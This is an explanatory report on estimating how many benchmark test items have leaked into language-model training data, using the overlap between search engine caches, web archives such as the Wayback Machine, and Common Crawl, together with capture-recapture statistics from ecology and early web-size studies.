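# Estimating Benchmark Leakage from the Overlap Between Web Caches and Archives

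## Benchmark leakage and the idea of checking the public web

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what an AI model can do and to compare it with other models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens them to standardized tests. Dozens are in common use for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice test questions on academic and professional subjects. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic word problems. In SWE-bench, the model has to fix real bugs in open-source software. A benchmark item is a single question or task, together with its answer if it has one.

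Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reduces benchmarking to one trick: split the data into a training set and a test set, let developers use the training set however they like, and rank the models on the test set. The ranking is meaningful only if the two sets stay separate. Keeping them separate is difficult for language models, because developers train them on text from a large part of the public web, where the test questions often appear too. Benchmark items that end up in a model's training data have leaked, and their presence there is called contamination.

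### What a leaked question does to a score

Training adjusts a model so that, given the start of a passage, it assigns a high probability to the words that come next. If the passage is a test question followed by its answer, the model becomes more likely to produce that answer when it is given the question again. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) includes an example from MMLU that begins "The flaw in Anderson's ACT theory was that some considered it" and leaves a blank. The right option is that the theory was untestable. A model that has learned some cognitive psychology can choose that option, but a model whose training text included the completed sentence can also choose it and get the same mark.

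*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a widely used 500-task version of SWE-bench. OpenAI compares benchmark leakage to students seeing the problems and solutions before an exam. Those students may not have memorized the answers, but they will do better than students who have not seen them. Partial exposure can be enough for a model to solve a task. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model solved the task, and its written reasoning included a recollection of roughly when the parameter was added to the software.

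If a share *c* of the items has leaked, and the model answers a fraction *p* of the unseen items correctly and a fraction *q* of the leaked ones, its score is (1 − *c*)*p* + *cq*. This is *c*(*q* − *p*) higher than *p*, the score it would get without leakage. Li and colleagues tested a small multilingual model called Yi 6B on C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese exam questions. It scored 67% on items they had not found in a large public crawl of the web and 80% on items they had. About 46% of the items were in the second group, so the inflation comes to roughly six points. This estimate may overstate the effect of leakage, because it assumes that Yi's training data held those pages and that the questions on them were no easier than the rest. On MMLU, the same comparison showed no consistent gain across models, so *q* − *p* has to be measured separately from the count of leaked items, which gives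 only *c*.

How much of the item leaked also matters. Leaking the question with its answer is generally worse than leaking the question alone, because the model can memorize the pair. It is also more common. Of the 4,077 MMLU items that Li and colleagues found in the crawl, 3,399 appeared with their answers.

The obvious defence is secrecy. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators that keeping questions or answers private lowers the risk. The US standards agency NIST has announced a programme that tests models on data it keeps private. But benchmarks lose users when they keep data secret. The makers of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, withheld their test set, and Li and colleagues observe that outside evaluation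 platforms switched to the public validation questions.

### How test questions reach the web, and then a model

Some benchmarks are built from material that was public on the web before the benchmark existed. The SWE-bench tasks are resolved bug reports from 12 public code repositories on GitHub, each paired with the change that fixed it. HellaSwag draws on the how-to site WikiHow, and MMLU contains exam questions compiled from documents posted online.

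Publishing a benchmark puts more copies of its items online. The makers upload the items to a dataset host such as Hugging Face or to a code repository, and print a few in the accompanying paper. Quiz and exam-preparation sites carry the same questions, and bloggers quote the ones they find striking. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists repository files, blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the routes into training data. It also lists two routes that don't require a public page: the question-and-answer sets that developers use to fine-tune a finished model, and deliberate inclusion by someone who wants a better score.

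Benchmark text is hard to keep out of training data once it is public. The first release of MMLU came with a list of web addresses for developers to exclude from training. Li and colleagues found that this list would have prevented only 1.5% of the cases of leakage they detected. Excluding the entire sites, rather than just the listed pages, would have prevented 21%. They found 8.7% of MMLU in crawls from 2017 to 2020, and 29.1% in crawls from late 2020 to late 2023. For Winogrande, whose items were written from scratch, the figure in the later period was 1.1%.

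These pages reach a model through a crawler, a program that fetches web pages and follows their links to find more. The most important public crawl is Common Crawl, which Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, describes as the largest freely available collection of its kind. Common Crawl is a non-profit that has collected pages since 2008 and publishes a new crawl about once a month. The January 2026 crawl contains 2.30 billion pages, according to Purdue RCAC (2026), a university computing centre that keeps a copy. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists the pages crawlers should not fetch, and prioritises pages near the well-linked core of the web.

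Few developers train on the raw crawl. Most use plain text that has been extracted from it, filtered by language and quality, and stripped of duplicates. Google made the training set C4 this way in 2019 from a single Common Crawl snapshot, and RefinedWeb and FineWeb are later sets of the same kind. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation count in which at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had used filtered versions of its data. That makes Common Crawl a reasonable first place to look for a leak, but the Mozilla Foundation (2024) stresses that it is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it, and that sites such as Facebook and the New York Times block most or all of its crawling.

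### Where an outsider can look

Developers of closed models rarely let anyone search their training data. An outsider can search other stored copies of the web instead. A source is any stored copy or index that one can check for an item, and a source captures an item when it holds a page with that item on it. Four kinds matter here:

- A search engine index records which words occur on which pages, so that the engine can answer queries.
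- A search engine cache holds the engine's own saved copy of a page, for readers who cannot open the live one.
- A web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, keeps dated copies so that people can see what a page used to contain.
- Common Crawl supplies pages in bulk to people who want to process the web by computer.

None of the four exists to detect leaked test questions, and they hold different parts of the web.

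### Three shares that are easy to confuse

A benchmark item is publicly retrievable if it appears on at least one web page that anyone, including a crawler, can fetch without a login or payment. The public share of a benchmark is the fraction of its items that are publicly retrievable. The crawl share is the fraction that a particular crawl captured. The training share is the fraction in a particular model's training data, and is the share that matters for that model's score.

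Li and colleagues' figures separate the public share from the crawl share, at least roughly. They searched for each item with Microsoft's Bing, then checked whether Common Crawl had the pages that Bing returned. For MMLU, Bing found 4,285 of 13,987 items and Common Crawl had 4,077 of those, nearly all. For Winogrande, Bing found 54 of 1,267 and Common Crawl had 14. Both counts are best read as minimums, since Bing can miss a public page and the second step never looked beyond Bing's results. (Li and colleagues call an item "contaminated" once they find it in Common Crawl. In the stricter sense used here, that is evidence of contamination and no more.)

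The share of a benchmark found in a web crawl can also change sharply while the benchmark stays public. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for exact text search over 83 terabytes of internet text. Their public bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, lists the share of each benchmark found in each crawl. For GSM8K, the shares in three consecutive crawls from 2025 were 0.7%, 74.2% and 7.3%. The most likely reason is that the crawler happened to fetch different pages.

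One SWE-bench task, django__django-11099, illustrates how all three differ. It concerns a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites, that let usernames end in a line break.

Anyone can retrieve the task, because the repository and its history are public. Yet the bulletin reports 0.0% of SWE-bench in four of the six 2025 crawls it covers. With 500 tasks, one match would have shown as 0.2%, so none of those four crawls contained a match for this task. The bulletin counts an item only if most of its text appears word for word, so a zero does not prove that the task was absent. OpenAI reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers. It is hard to see how the model could have done that without training on the text, which may have come from an older crawl or from a collection of code that never passed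 through Common Crawl.

A search can also overestimate leakage. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on two Nvidia models, describes questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam turning up in data the developers had gathered for training. The developers removed the ones they found before training began, but a search of the gathered data would still have counted those questions as leaked.

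### From overlap to leakage

The overlap between several sources can be used to estimate how many public items they all missed. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items. A search engine finds 60 of them, a web archive holds 50, and 30 are in both. The engine therefore found 30 of the archive's 50, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all public items, then about 100 items are public, which is half the benchmark. The two sources together hold 80 different items, so both missed about 20 public ones.

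Ecologists have long estimated animal populations this way, using a method called capture-recapture, in which they mark one catch and count the marked animals in the next. This report draws on separate lines of work to apply the method to benchmark items and to extend the inference from the public web to a model's training data. The inference depends on five premises. Premises 1 to 3 support the estimate of the public share, and premises 4 and 5 extend it to a model. The following sections test each premise against published data.

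1. The sources sample the same population of public copies. If an archive concentrates on government sites and a search engine on forums, the overlap between them says little about either.
2. They sample it independently, or an analyst can correct for the dependence. In the example above, the engine's 60% success rate on the archive's items has to hold for the items the archive lacks.
3. A text match identifies the item. A short question can match an unrelated page by accident, and a translated one can escape the search altogether: the Nemotron developers found problems from a mathematics benchmark in Chinese, sharing almost no wording with the originals.
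4. What open crawls hold, training data tends to hold. Developers discard much of what they collect and add material that no open crawl contains, so this is a claim about tendencies.
5. The copy predates the model's data cutoff, the date after which its developers collected no more training text. A page that first appeared in 2025 cannot have leaked anything into a model whose data ends in 2024.

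## How much of the web caches and archives hold

Most of what we know about the contents of web caches and archives comes from research on digital preservation, which aims to keep pages readable after their owners take them down. Researchers wanted to know how much of a lost website they could rebuild from other people's copies. An auditor looking for leaked test questions needs much the same measurements: how much each source holds, how much two sources overlap, and how out of date the copies are.

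### Coverage, overlap and staleness

Coverage is the share of a stated population of pages that a source holds. If *P* is the population, *A* is the set of pages in the source, and vertical bars count the pages in a set, coverage is |*A* ∩ *P*| / |*P*|. Nobody has a list of every page on the web, so researchers sample addresses from some collection, look each one up in the source and report the share they find. The result applies to the collection they sampled, not to the whole web. A source might hold 90% of the pages in a web directory but 10% of the pages people send each other links to.

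Overlap is the set of pages that two sources both hold, *A* ∩ *B*. Studies usually give it as a percentage, and the figure depends on whose pages are in the denominator. In *Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language*, AlSum, Weigle and colleagues (2013) collected website names through the search pages of nine archives and looked each name up in the others. The UK Government Web Archive held 41% of the sites they found through the British Library's archive, but the British Library held only 14% of the sites they found through the UK Government Web Archive.

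A stored copy is fresh until the live page first changes after the crawl, and its staleness is the time since that change. Researchers can rarely observe this directly, because a web server reports at most the date of a page's latest change. *Characterization of Search Engine Caches*, a 2007 conference paper by McCown and Nelson, instead measured the number of days from the date of the copy to the date of the page's latest change, or zero if the copy was newer. This measure can greatly understate staleness. Suppose a search engine copies a page on 1 January, the owner edits it on 3 January, and a researcher checks both on 1 March. The measured staleness is two days, but the copy has been out of date for eight weeks.

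### Four search engine caches in 2006

McCown and Nelson believed theirs was the first quantitative study of what search engine caches contain. In February 2006 they sent 5,200 one-word queries to each of four search engines: Ask, Google, MSN (the forerunner of Bing) and Yahoo. They drew the words at random from an English dictionary and randomly chose one of the first 100 results for each query. They tried to download each chosen page from the live web and from the engine's cache, and checked how many copies of its address the Internet Archive held from each year.

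| Search engine | Results with a cached copy | Results in the Internet Archive | Results in neither | Cached copies that were stale | Median staleness of the stale copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 9% | 45% | 55% | 16% | 12 days |
| Google | 80% | 44% | 5% | 20% | 7 days |
| MSN | 93% | 52% | 4% | 12% | 5 days |
| Yahoo | 80% | 41% | 11% | 17% | 17 days |

Three of the four search engines kept a copy of nearly everything they listed. The Internet Archive held only 46% of the sampled addresses on average, partly because in those years it published copies six to twelve months after collecting them, so new pages were unlikely to be there. The caches and the Archive complemented each other well, and only one in twenty of Google's results was in neither.

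That last figure may be too low. McCown and Nelson's cross-tabulation of caches against the Archive implies that Google had cached 91% of its results, while their main count gives 80%, and they do not explain the difference. (The same cross-tabulation can show whether a cache and the Archive tended to hold the same pages, a calculation that comes later.)

The caches also kept some pages that had disappeared. About 5% of Google's results no longer opened, and Google had a cached copy of roughly four in five of those. This is useful to an auditor because a page that is gone today may still have been public when a developer collected training data.

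McCown and Nelson acknowledge that their sample favours pages in English, pages with a lot of text (which match more queries), and popular pages (which rank higher). The first two biases do little harm if the aim is to find English test questions, since a page full of questions has a lot of text. The bias towards popular pages matters more because, although a benchmark's own repository is easy to find, a sample of top-100 results has few pages like a student's revision page that copies one question. The sample also excludes pages that no engine had indexed, so the cached shares apply to each engine's index, not to the whole web.

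### How closely the copies matched the live pages

The stale shares in the table are based on about a third of the sample, because only 46% of the live pages had a valid date of last change, and only 71% of those also had a date on the cached copy. Of the pages with both dates, 84% had an up-to-date copy. Pages that a server generates for each visitor typically have no date of last change and are likely to change often, so the true stale share was probably higher.

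Yahoo's stale copies had a median staleness of 17 days but a mean of 92 days, because a few were years behind. The worst was 1,422 days behind, compared with 27 days for MSN's worst.

Only 19% of the cached copies were identical to the live page. To measure how much the rest differed, McCown and Nelson removed the formatting code and counted the ten-word sequences that the cached and live versions shared. On average, the two versions shared 72% of these sequences.

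This measure is sensitive to small edits. A page of 200 words contains 191 ten-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle of the page breaks ten of them. Five such changes, spread well apart, reduce the shared portion to 74%, although 195 of the 200 words are the same. An average of 72% could therefore come from copies that differ from the live page only in a date, a visitor counter and a few links, or from a mixture of untouched pages and completely rewritten ones.

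New links in a page's margin leave a test question intact, but a rewrite of the page may remove it. McCown and Nelson found no clear relationship between how stale a copy was and how similar it was to the live page. A copy that was 100 days stale was about as likely to resemble the live page as one that was a day stale. An auditor therefore has to search the text of the stored copy, whatever its date.

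All four engines appeared to cut off their cached copies at a fixed size, about one megabyte for Ask, Google and MSN and 215 kilobytes for Yahoo. This affected only about 3% of cached pages, but it would affect a benchmark published as a single file larger than the limit. The cache would hold only the first questions, and someone who just checked whether the address was present would count the whole benchmark as captured.

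### Whole websites do worse than search results

The combined figures for Google and MSN suggest that caches and the Archive together missed very little. *Factors Affecting Website Reconstruction from the Web Infrastructure* (McCown, Diawara and Nelson, 2007), published the same year, is less encouraging. The researchers chose 300 websites at random from a large web directory. Every week for 14 weeks, they downloaded every file they could reach on each site and tried to rebuild the site from the Internet Archive and the caches of Google, MSN and Yahoo.

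On average, the four sources held 61% of a site's files, including 77% of its ordinary web pages but only 42% of its images. This sample covered everything on each site, including pages many clicks from the front page, whereas the earlier one contained only pages that a search engine had ranked in its top 100 for some word.

The best predictors of whether a file survived were Google's PageRank (a score based largely on links from other pages), the number of clicks from the site's front page, and the file's age. New files were generally the hardest to recover. But these three factors accounted for only about 15% of the variation, so they show a tendency but cannot predict whether a given page survived. The tendency is unhelpful for an auditor, because a benchmark question copied onto a new page deep inside a little-known site is unlikely to be in any cache or archive.

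### The same archives, four different answers

Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012), in *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, put the question of coverage directly. Between November 2010 and January 2011 they collected 1,000 addresses from each of four places:

- DMOZ, a web directory that grew from users' submissions. The researchers merged 100 snapshots of it from 2000 to 2010, so many of the addresses were old.
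- Delicious, a service on which people saved and shared bookmarks. They took addresses that users had recently added.
- Bitly, which turns long web addresses into short ones. They generated random short codes and kept the first 1,000 that led somewhere.
- Search engines. They sent in random five-word phrases and used a published sampling procedure to counteract the engines' preference for popular pages.

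The researchers then looked for copies of the page at each address in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, in several smaller archives, and in the caches of Google, Bing and Yahoo.

| Where the addresses came from | At least one copy anywhere | At least one copy, leaving out search engine caches | In the Wayback Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMOZ | 90.7% | 79% | 78.3% |
| Delicious | 97.5% | 68% | 40.8% |
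| Bitly | 35.2% | 16% | 7.0% |
| Search engines | 77.5% | 19% | 17.0% |

With 1,000 addresses in each sample, chance alone moves a percentage by about three points either way. The differences in the table are far larger, so they reflect where the addresses came from.

The paper's well-known estimate that 35% to 90% of the web is archived runs from the Bitly figure to the DMOZ figure and leaves out the Delicious figure, which was higher. AlSum and colleagues later quoted a lower range of 16% to 79%, which comes from the same two samples without the caches. Those lower figures appear in the slides that Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2011) presented at a conference. The slides also give 88% for the search engine sample with caches included, but the paper reports that 225 of those 1,000 addresses had no copy, which makes it 77.5%.

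The highest figures are partly circular. The Internet Archive used DMOZ as a list of starting points for its crawler, so a sample from DMOZ was bound to have high coverage there. Similarly, search engine caches supplied most of the search engine sample's coverage, which falls from 77.5% to 19% without them. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that public interest in a page makes it more likely to be archived. People had chosen to submit the DMOZ and Delicious addresses, whereas many Bitly links may lead to private or temporary pages.

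The two Old Dominion studies show how little a single coverage figure is worth. In 2006 the Archive held 46% of the pages that search engines returned, but less than five years later it held 17%. The Archive had not shrunk, but the later sample corrected for popularity, unlike the earlier one. The Archive's publishing delay also seems to have been long, since under 0.1% of its copies in the later study dated from after 2008. In *How Much of the Web is Archived?*, a blog post by one of the researchers, Weigle (2011) suspects that the old version of the Wayback Machine they had used caused the gap.

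None of the four samples resembles the pages that carry test questions. A benchmark's official page on a dataset host is well known and widely linked, so its chance of being archived is probably closer to that of the Delicious addresses. A quiz site that reuses a few of the questions looks more like the search engine sample. An auditor who measures coverage on official pages and applies it to every copy of a question will therefore overestimate how much the archives hold.

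The study also counted how often archives copied each page. They had copied at most 31.3% of the addresses in any sample more than once a month. The earliest copy proves that a page existed by then, but archives copy most pages infrequently, so the page may have been public for months or years before. For example, a page first archived in March may still have been public before a model's training data ended in January.

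### The Wayback Machine and the other archives

By 2013 the Internet Archive held far more of the web than other archives did. AlSum and colleagues compared twelve archives and found that it held between 79% and 98% of the websites in each of their samples, so it was in effect a superset of the rest. The other archives had little in common with one another because most concentrated on one country or language.

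These high figures are for home pages. AlSum and colleagues shortened every address to the name of the site, so a site counted as covered if the archive had its home page. This lowered the measured coverage of some smaller archives. The British Library's archive had the home page for only 77% of the sites that its own search returned, in part because it had sometimes saved only an inner page. Test questions are nearly always on inner pages, where an archive's coverage can be quite different.

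A more recent study from Old Dominion University, *The Wayback Machine is now much larger than the sum of all …* (2025), looked at inner pages. It sampled stories from the site maps (lists of pages that a site publishes for crawlers) of four news outlets: Al Jazeera in Arabic, Al Jazeera in English, Al Arabiya and Arab News. For each year from 1999 to 2022, it took the stories from one day with a typical number of stories, for 4,116 addresses in total.

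Archives held 2,269 of the stories, or 55%. The other 45% had no archived copy, although they were still on the live web and any crawler could have fetched them. Archives covered recent stories much better, missing 21% of those from 2013 to 2022 compared with 65% of the older ones.

The Wayback Machine held 2,263 of the 2,269 stories, and the archives independent of it held 108 in total. The six stories missing from the Wayback Machine were all in another archive, and all dated from before 2013.

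The total number of stories is known, so these figures also provide a rough check on estimating from overlap. The other archives held 108 stories, and the Wayback Machine had 102 of them, or 94%. If it had 94% of all the stories, there would be about 2,400 in total, but there were 4,116. The estimate was too low because stories saved by one archive were much more likely than the rest to be in another. It was meant to count the stories that no archive held, and it missed most of them.

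News stories in two languages from four outlets are a narrow sample, and the proportions may differ for code repositories or exam sites. But the Wayback Machine's dominance is probably not limited to news. Several archives that were active in 2013 had closed by 2022, and the study found no sign that the surviving ones had grown at a similar pace.

### Closed caches and blocked crawlers

Search engine caches were the other large store of copies, but the best known, Google's, is gone. In January 2024 Google removed the link to its cached pages from search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Drops Cache Link From Search Results* reports that Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, confirmed the decision and explained that the feature dated from a time when pages often failed to load. A typed command still opened cached pages that February, but Google told Search Engine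 Land that it would soon remove the cache completely (*Google Search officially retires cache link*).

It is less clear whether Bing's cache is still available. A reply in a Google help forum thread that Bogdanov (2024) started that January mentions that Bing and DuckDuckGo still gave access to cached copies. A forum post that old is weak evidence, so an auditor should test whether cached copies still open before planning to use them.

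The loss of the caches matters less for detecting leaks than the 2010 figures suggest. Caches supplied more than half of all coverage in the search engine sample, but they kept only the latest version of a page, and Ainsworth and colleagues observed that Google and Bing kept theirs for a month at most. An auditor usually wants to know what was public before a model's data cutoff, often a year or more earlier, and a month-old copy provides little evidence of that. Auditors have mainly lost the chance to catch pages that had disappeared within the past few weeks.

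The Wayback Machine has kept growing. It contains more than a trillion archived pages, according to the digital rights group EFF. Many of these must be repeated copies of pages at the same addresses, since each address it held in the DMOZ sample of 2010 had 71 copies on average. But a growing number of sites try to keep its crawler out because they fear that AI companies will take their text from the Archive instead of paying for it.

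Reddit blocked the Wayback Machine in 2025, Fortune (2026) reports, and news publishers followed. In January 2026, the news-industry publication Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites in nine countries that instructed at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers not to visit, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. USA Today Co. owned 87% of these sites and had added the instruction during 2025.

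Nieman Lab's *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) reports that the count had reached 382 by May, including 342 local outlets. Some of the rise may come from a wider search, because Nieman Lab found some of the additional sites by checking more sites by hand. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) notes that the list now includes many papers owned by McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing.

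These counts come from robots.txt files, whose rules are only requests. The Intercept (2023) reports that the Internet Archive announced in 2017 that it would stop following them and asked site owners who wanted to be left out to send an email instead. The 382 sites have therefore tried to limit the Archive's access, but some may not have succeeded. The New York Times has also added technical barriers that EFF describes as going beyond robots.txt.

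The Guardian lets the Internet Archive's crawler in but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages and keeps its content out of the API, according to a summary of WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). The Archive may therefore hold Guardian articles that outsiders can't find there, so a failed lookup doesn't show that the Archive lacks a copy.

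The newspaper blocks probably matter little for most benchmarks, since few test questions appear in local papers, but they do matter for benchmarks built from news articles. Reddit is likely to be a greater loss, because people post and discuss test questions there. A block on crawling stops new copies but doesn't remove old ones, so an auditor can still look for material that was on these sites before the block.

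The blocks also tend to make separate sources miss the same pages. The New York Times, for example, now blocks both the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* quotes Michael Nelson, a co-author of the 2007 and 2012 studies, who sees both organisations as collateral damage in the dispute over AI training. An item that appears only on sites that block both will be missing from both, and the overlap between them will not show that it exists.

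### Sources an auditor can still use

The three large sources that remain are the live index of a search engine, the Wayback Machine and Common Crawl. They differ in which queries an auditor can run on them.

An auditor can paste a question into a search engine and see where it appears. With the cache gone, the auditor can check only the live page, which may have changed since a model's developers collected their data.

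The Wayback Machine finds pages by address, not by the words on them. Searching for a question and then looking up the resulting addresses in the archive is a good way to date a page. But it is useless for estimating how many public questions the search engine missed, because this procedure can only confirm questions that the search had already found.

To use the archive as a separate source, an auditor has to start from the archive's own holdings. McCown and colleagues did something similar when they rebuilt websites. They got a list of every address each source had stored for a site, then downloaded the copies. An auditor could do this for dataset hosts, code repositories and quiz sites, and search the downloaded text for benchmark items. This method is slow and covers only the sites the auditor thought of, and the Archive restricts bulk downloading to prevent abuse.

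Common Crawl is the easiest of the three to search on a large scale because its data is available in bulk. It also doesn't depend on a search engine's results, so it can turn up questions that a search engine missed. How much of the web each crawl holds is a separate question.

The smaller archives are useful mostly for individual pages. Archive-It runs on the Internet Archive's systems, so it should not count as a separate source. In the study of news stories, only four others returned anything: Archive.today, Perma.cc, Stanford's archive and Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive. Arquivo.pt has a full-text search, which AlSum and colleagues used in 2013, and its crawls extend well beyond Portuguese sites. Together, the four held under 3% of the stories. At that rate they would hold about 13 items from a benchmark of 500 public questions. That might be enough to establish when a particular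 question was online, but it is too few to estimate reliably how many the larger sources have missed.

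## Estimating what no source has found

Capture-recapture estimates how many public items two sources both missed. It uses the number of items in each source and the number found in both.

### The two-source estimate

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) traces the method to Petersen and Lincoln, who devised it independently. Petersen used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln used it in 1930 to estimate the number of waterfowl. The method applies to any search by two people or machines for a finite set of things.

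Suppose that *N* items are public. Source A holds *n*₁ of them, source B holds *n*₂, and *m* are in both. If B is no more likely to hold an item because A has it, B should hold about the same share of A's items as of all public items:

*m* / *n*₁ ≈ *n*₂ / *N*

Only *N* is unknown, so

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The two sources hold *n*₁ + *n*₂ − *m* different items between them, and subtracting these from *N* leaves the number that both missed:

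(*n*₁ − *m*) × (*n*₂ − *m*) / *m*

The first bracket is the number of items only A holds, and the second is the number only B holds. The estimate of what both sources missed is therefore small when their contents are nearly the same, and grows as they have less in common.

The formula breaks down at the extremes. With no overlap it divides by zero. If A holds everything that B holds, it implies that nothing is missing, even if A has three items and B has one. In 1951 Chapman proposed a correction that avoids the first problem and is more accurate when the overlap is small:

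*N* ≈ (*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

If A holds 20 items, B holds 10 and they share one, Lincoln-Petersen gives 200 and Chapman's formula gives about 115. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2019) reviews the errors of both. On average, Lincoln-Petersen is too high and Chapman's formula is slightly too low. Chapman's error is less than one item if the two sources are fairly small and the expected overlap is larger than the natural logarithm of the population size, which is about six for a population of 400. Chapman also proved that no formula can be right on average for every population and sample size.

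Webster and Kemp argue that Chapman's estimate is often too low, because it is close to the most probable value and the average can be much higher. When both searchers are looking for everything, they recommend adding one to each bracket in the formula for missed items. The two methods give similar results when the overlap is large. In one of their examples, two reviewers searched the same medical literature and found 177 and 265 relevant papers, with 171 in common. Webster and Kemp's formula gives 3.9 missed papers and Chapman's gives 3.3. In another example, two lists of 323 and 101 people have only three in common. Webster and Kemp's formula gives an estimated total of 11,014 and Chapman's gives 8,261. The first estimate has a standard deviation of 7,638, so neither is very useful.

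### Four assumptions

The estimate requires a closed population, independent sources, an equal chance of capture, and correct matching.

A population is closed if nothing joins or leaves it between the two captures. Suppose 400 items are public when A makes its copies, but 100 of them go offline and 100 others appear before B makes its own. Both sources could capture only 300 of the items, so the overlap is too small. The estimate is about 533 (400 × 400 / 300), which is more than the 500 items that were ever public. New items are less of a problem if none disappear, because the formula then estimates the number that are public at the later date. An auditor can limit the problem by comparing copies made at about the same time.

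The formula assumes that the sources are independent. This assumption fails if B's crawler gets its addresses from A. It can also fail when the sources have no contact, as with the archived news stories described earlier.

Webster and Kemp call an equal chance of capture the key assumption, although it is stricter than necessary. If one source were a random sample of the public items, the estimate would hold however strongly the other favoured popular pages. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, show that the expected share of a crawl's pages in such a random sample doesn't depend on how the crawler chose its pages. But no cache, archive or crawl is a random sample of the web. Webster and Kemp warn that the worst case is a group of items that is much harder to find than the rest. Both searchers miss most of that group,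 and they conclude that their searches were thorough because they found nearly all the same items outside it.

Matching can miss a copy or accept an unrelated page. These errors have different effects, which a worked example shows most clearly.

### The first use on the web

Paris and colleagues credit Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles with first applying these methods to the web. *Searching the Web* (Lawrence and Giles, 1999) describes the study, which they ran in December 1997. They sent 575 queries to six search engines: AltaVista, Excite, HotBot, Infoseek, Lycos and Northern Light. The queries came from employees of the NEC Research Institute, most of them scientists. They counted a page only if they could download it and it contained the search terms, and they left out any query for which they could not download every result.

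These counts covered only pages that matched the queries, so Lawrence and Giles used the overlap to estimate a share instead of a total. HotBot returned about 34% of the pages that AltaVista returned. If the engines were independent, HotBot covered about 34% of the publicly indexable web (the pages that search engines consider for indexing, which excludes those behind logins and search forms). HotBot reportedly indexed 110 million pages, so the publicly indexable web would have had about 320 million (110 million divided by 0.34). Dobra and Fienberg (2004), in *How Large Is the World Wide Web?*, point out that this is a Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the pages matching the queries, scaled up by HotBot's reported size.

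Lawrence and Giles called 320 million a lower bound because they knew the engines were not independent. Site owners could register their pages with any of the engines and tended to register with several. The engines also found pages by following links, so they all tended to index popular, well-linked pages. Both factors make the overlap larger than it would be by chance, which lowers the estimate. Lawrence and Giles reduced the dependence, but did not remove it, by using the two largest engines, which had room for more of the unregistered and less popular pages.

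### Relative sizes without independence

A month earlier, Krishna Bharat and Andrei Broder of Digital Equipment Corporation, which ran AltaVista, had measured overlap with a method that does not require the engines to be independent. In *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap of public Web search engines* (1998), they built a list of about 400,000 words from pages in the Yahoo directory and sent random combinations of them to AltaVista, Excite, HotBot and Infoseek. They picked one of the first 100 results at random, made a new query from that page's most distinctive words, and checked whether each of the other engines returned the same address. For each pair of engines, this gave the share of one engine's pages that the other also held.

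The ratio of two such shares is the ratio of the engines' sizes:

size of A / size of B = (share of B's pages in A) / (share of A's pages in B)

In November 1997, AltaVista had 50% of the pages sampled from HotBot, and HotBot had 39% of those sampled from AltaVista. AltaVista's index was therefore about 1.28 times as large as HotBot's. In the earlier notation, this ratio is *m* / *n*₂ divided by *m* / *n*₁, which equals *n*₁ / *n*₂ whether or not the engines tend to choose the same pages. But the formula doesn't include *N*, so the method gives only relative sizes and cannot count pages that neither engine holds.

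To get absolute numbers, Bharat and Broder needed outside information, so they used AltaVista's reported size of 100 million pages. They estimated that AltaVista held 62% of all the pages in the four engines, which meant the four together had about 160 million. AltaVista held about half of each of the other engines' pages, and they took this as a sign that the engines had built their indexes independently. If AltaVista also held half of the whole web, the web had about 200 million pages.

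This last step repeats the Lincoln-Petersen argument, which assumes independence, and the evidence for independence is weak. If all four engines favoured well-linked pages, AltaVista could hold half of each rival's index but a much smaller share of the pages its rivals had missed. Bharat and Broder recognised this bias and gave 200 million pages as a minimum.

Dobra and Fienberg attribute the gap between the two studies partly to the queries. Scientists search for obscure pages, which few engines share, so Lawrence and Giles may have measured too little overlap. Random words tend to match long pages, which several engines are likely to have indexed, so Bharat and Broder may have measured too much. Bharat and Broder had some direct evidence of this from preliminary tests, in which the overlap fell when they sampled from inside AltaVista's index instead of through queries.

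The absolute figures also depend on the size each search engine reported. Bharat and Broder cite a trade site that put HotBot at 80 million pages in November 1997. With that number instead of 110 million, Lawrence and Giles's estimate would have been about 235 million.

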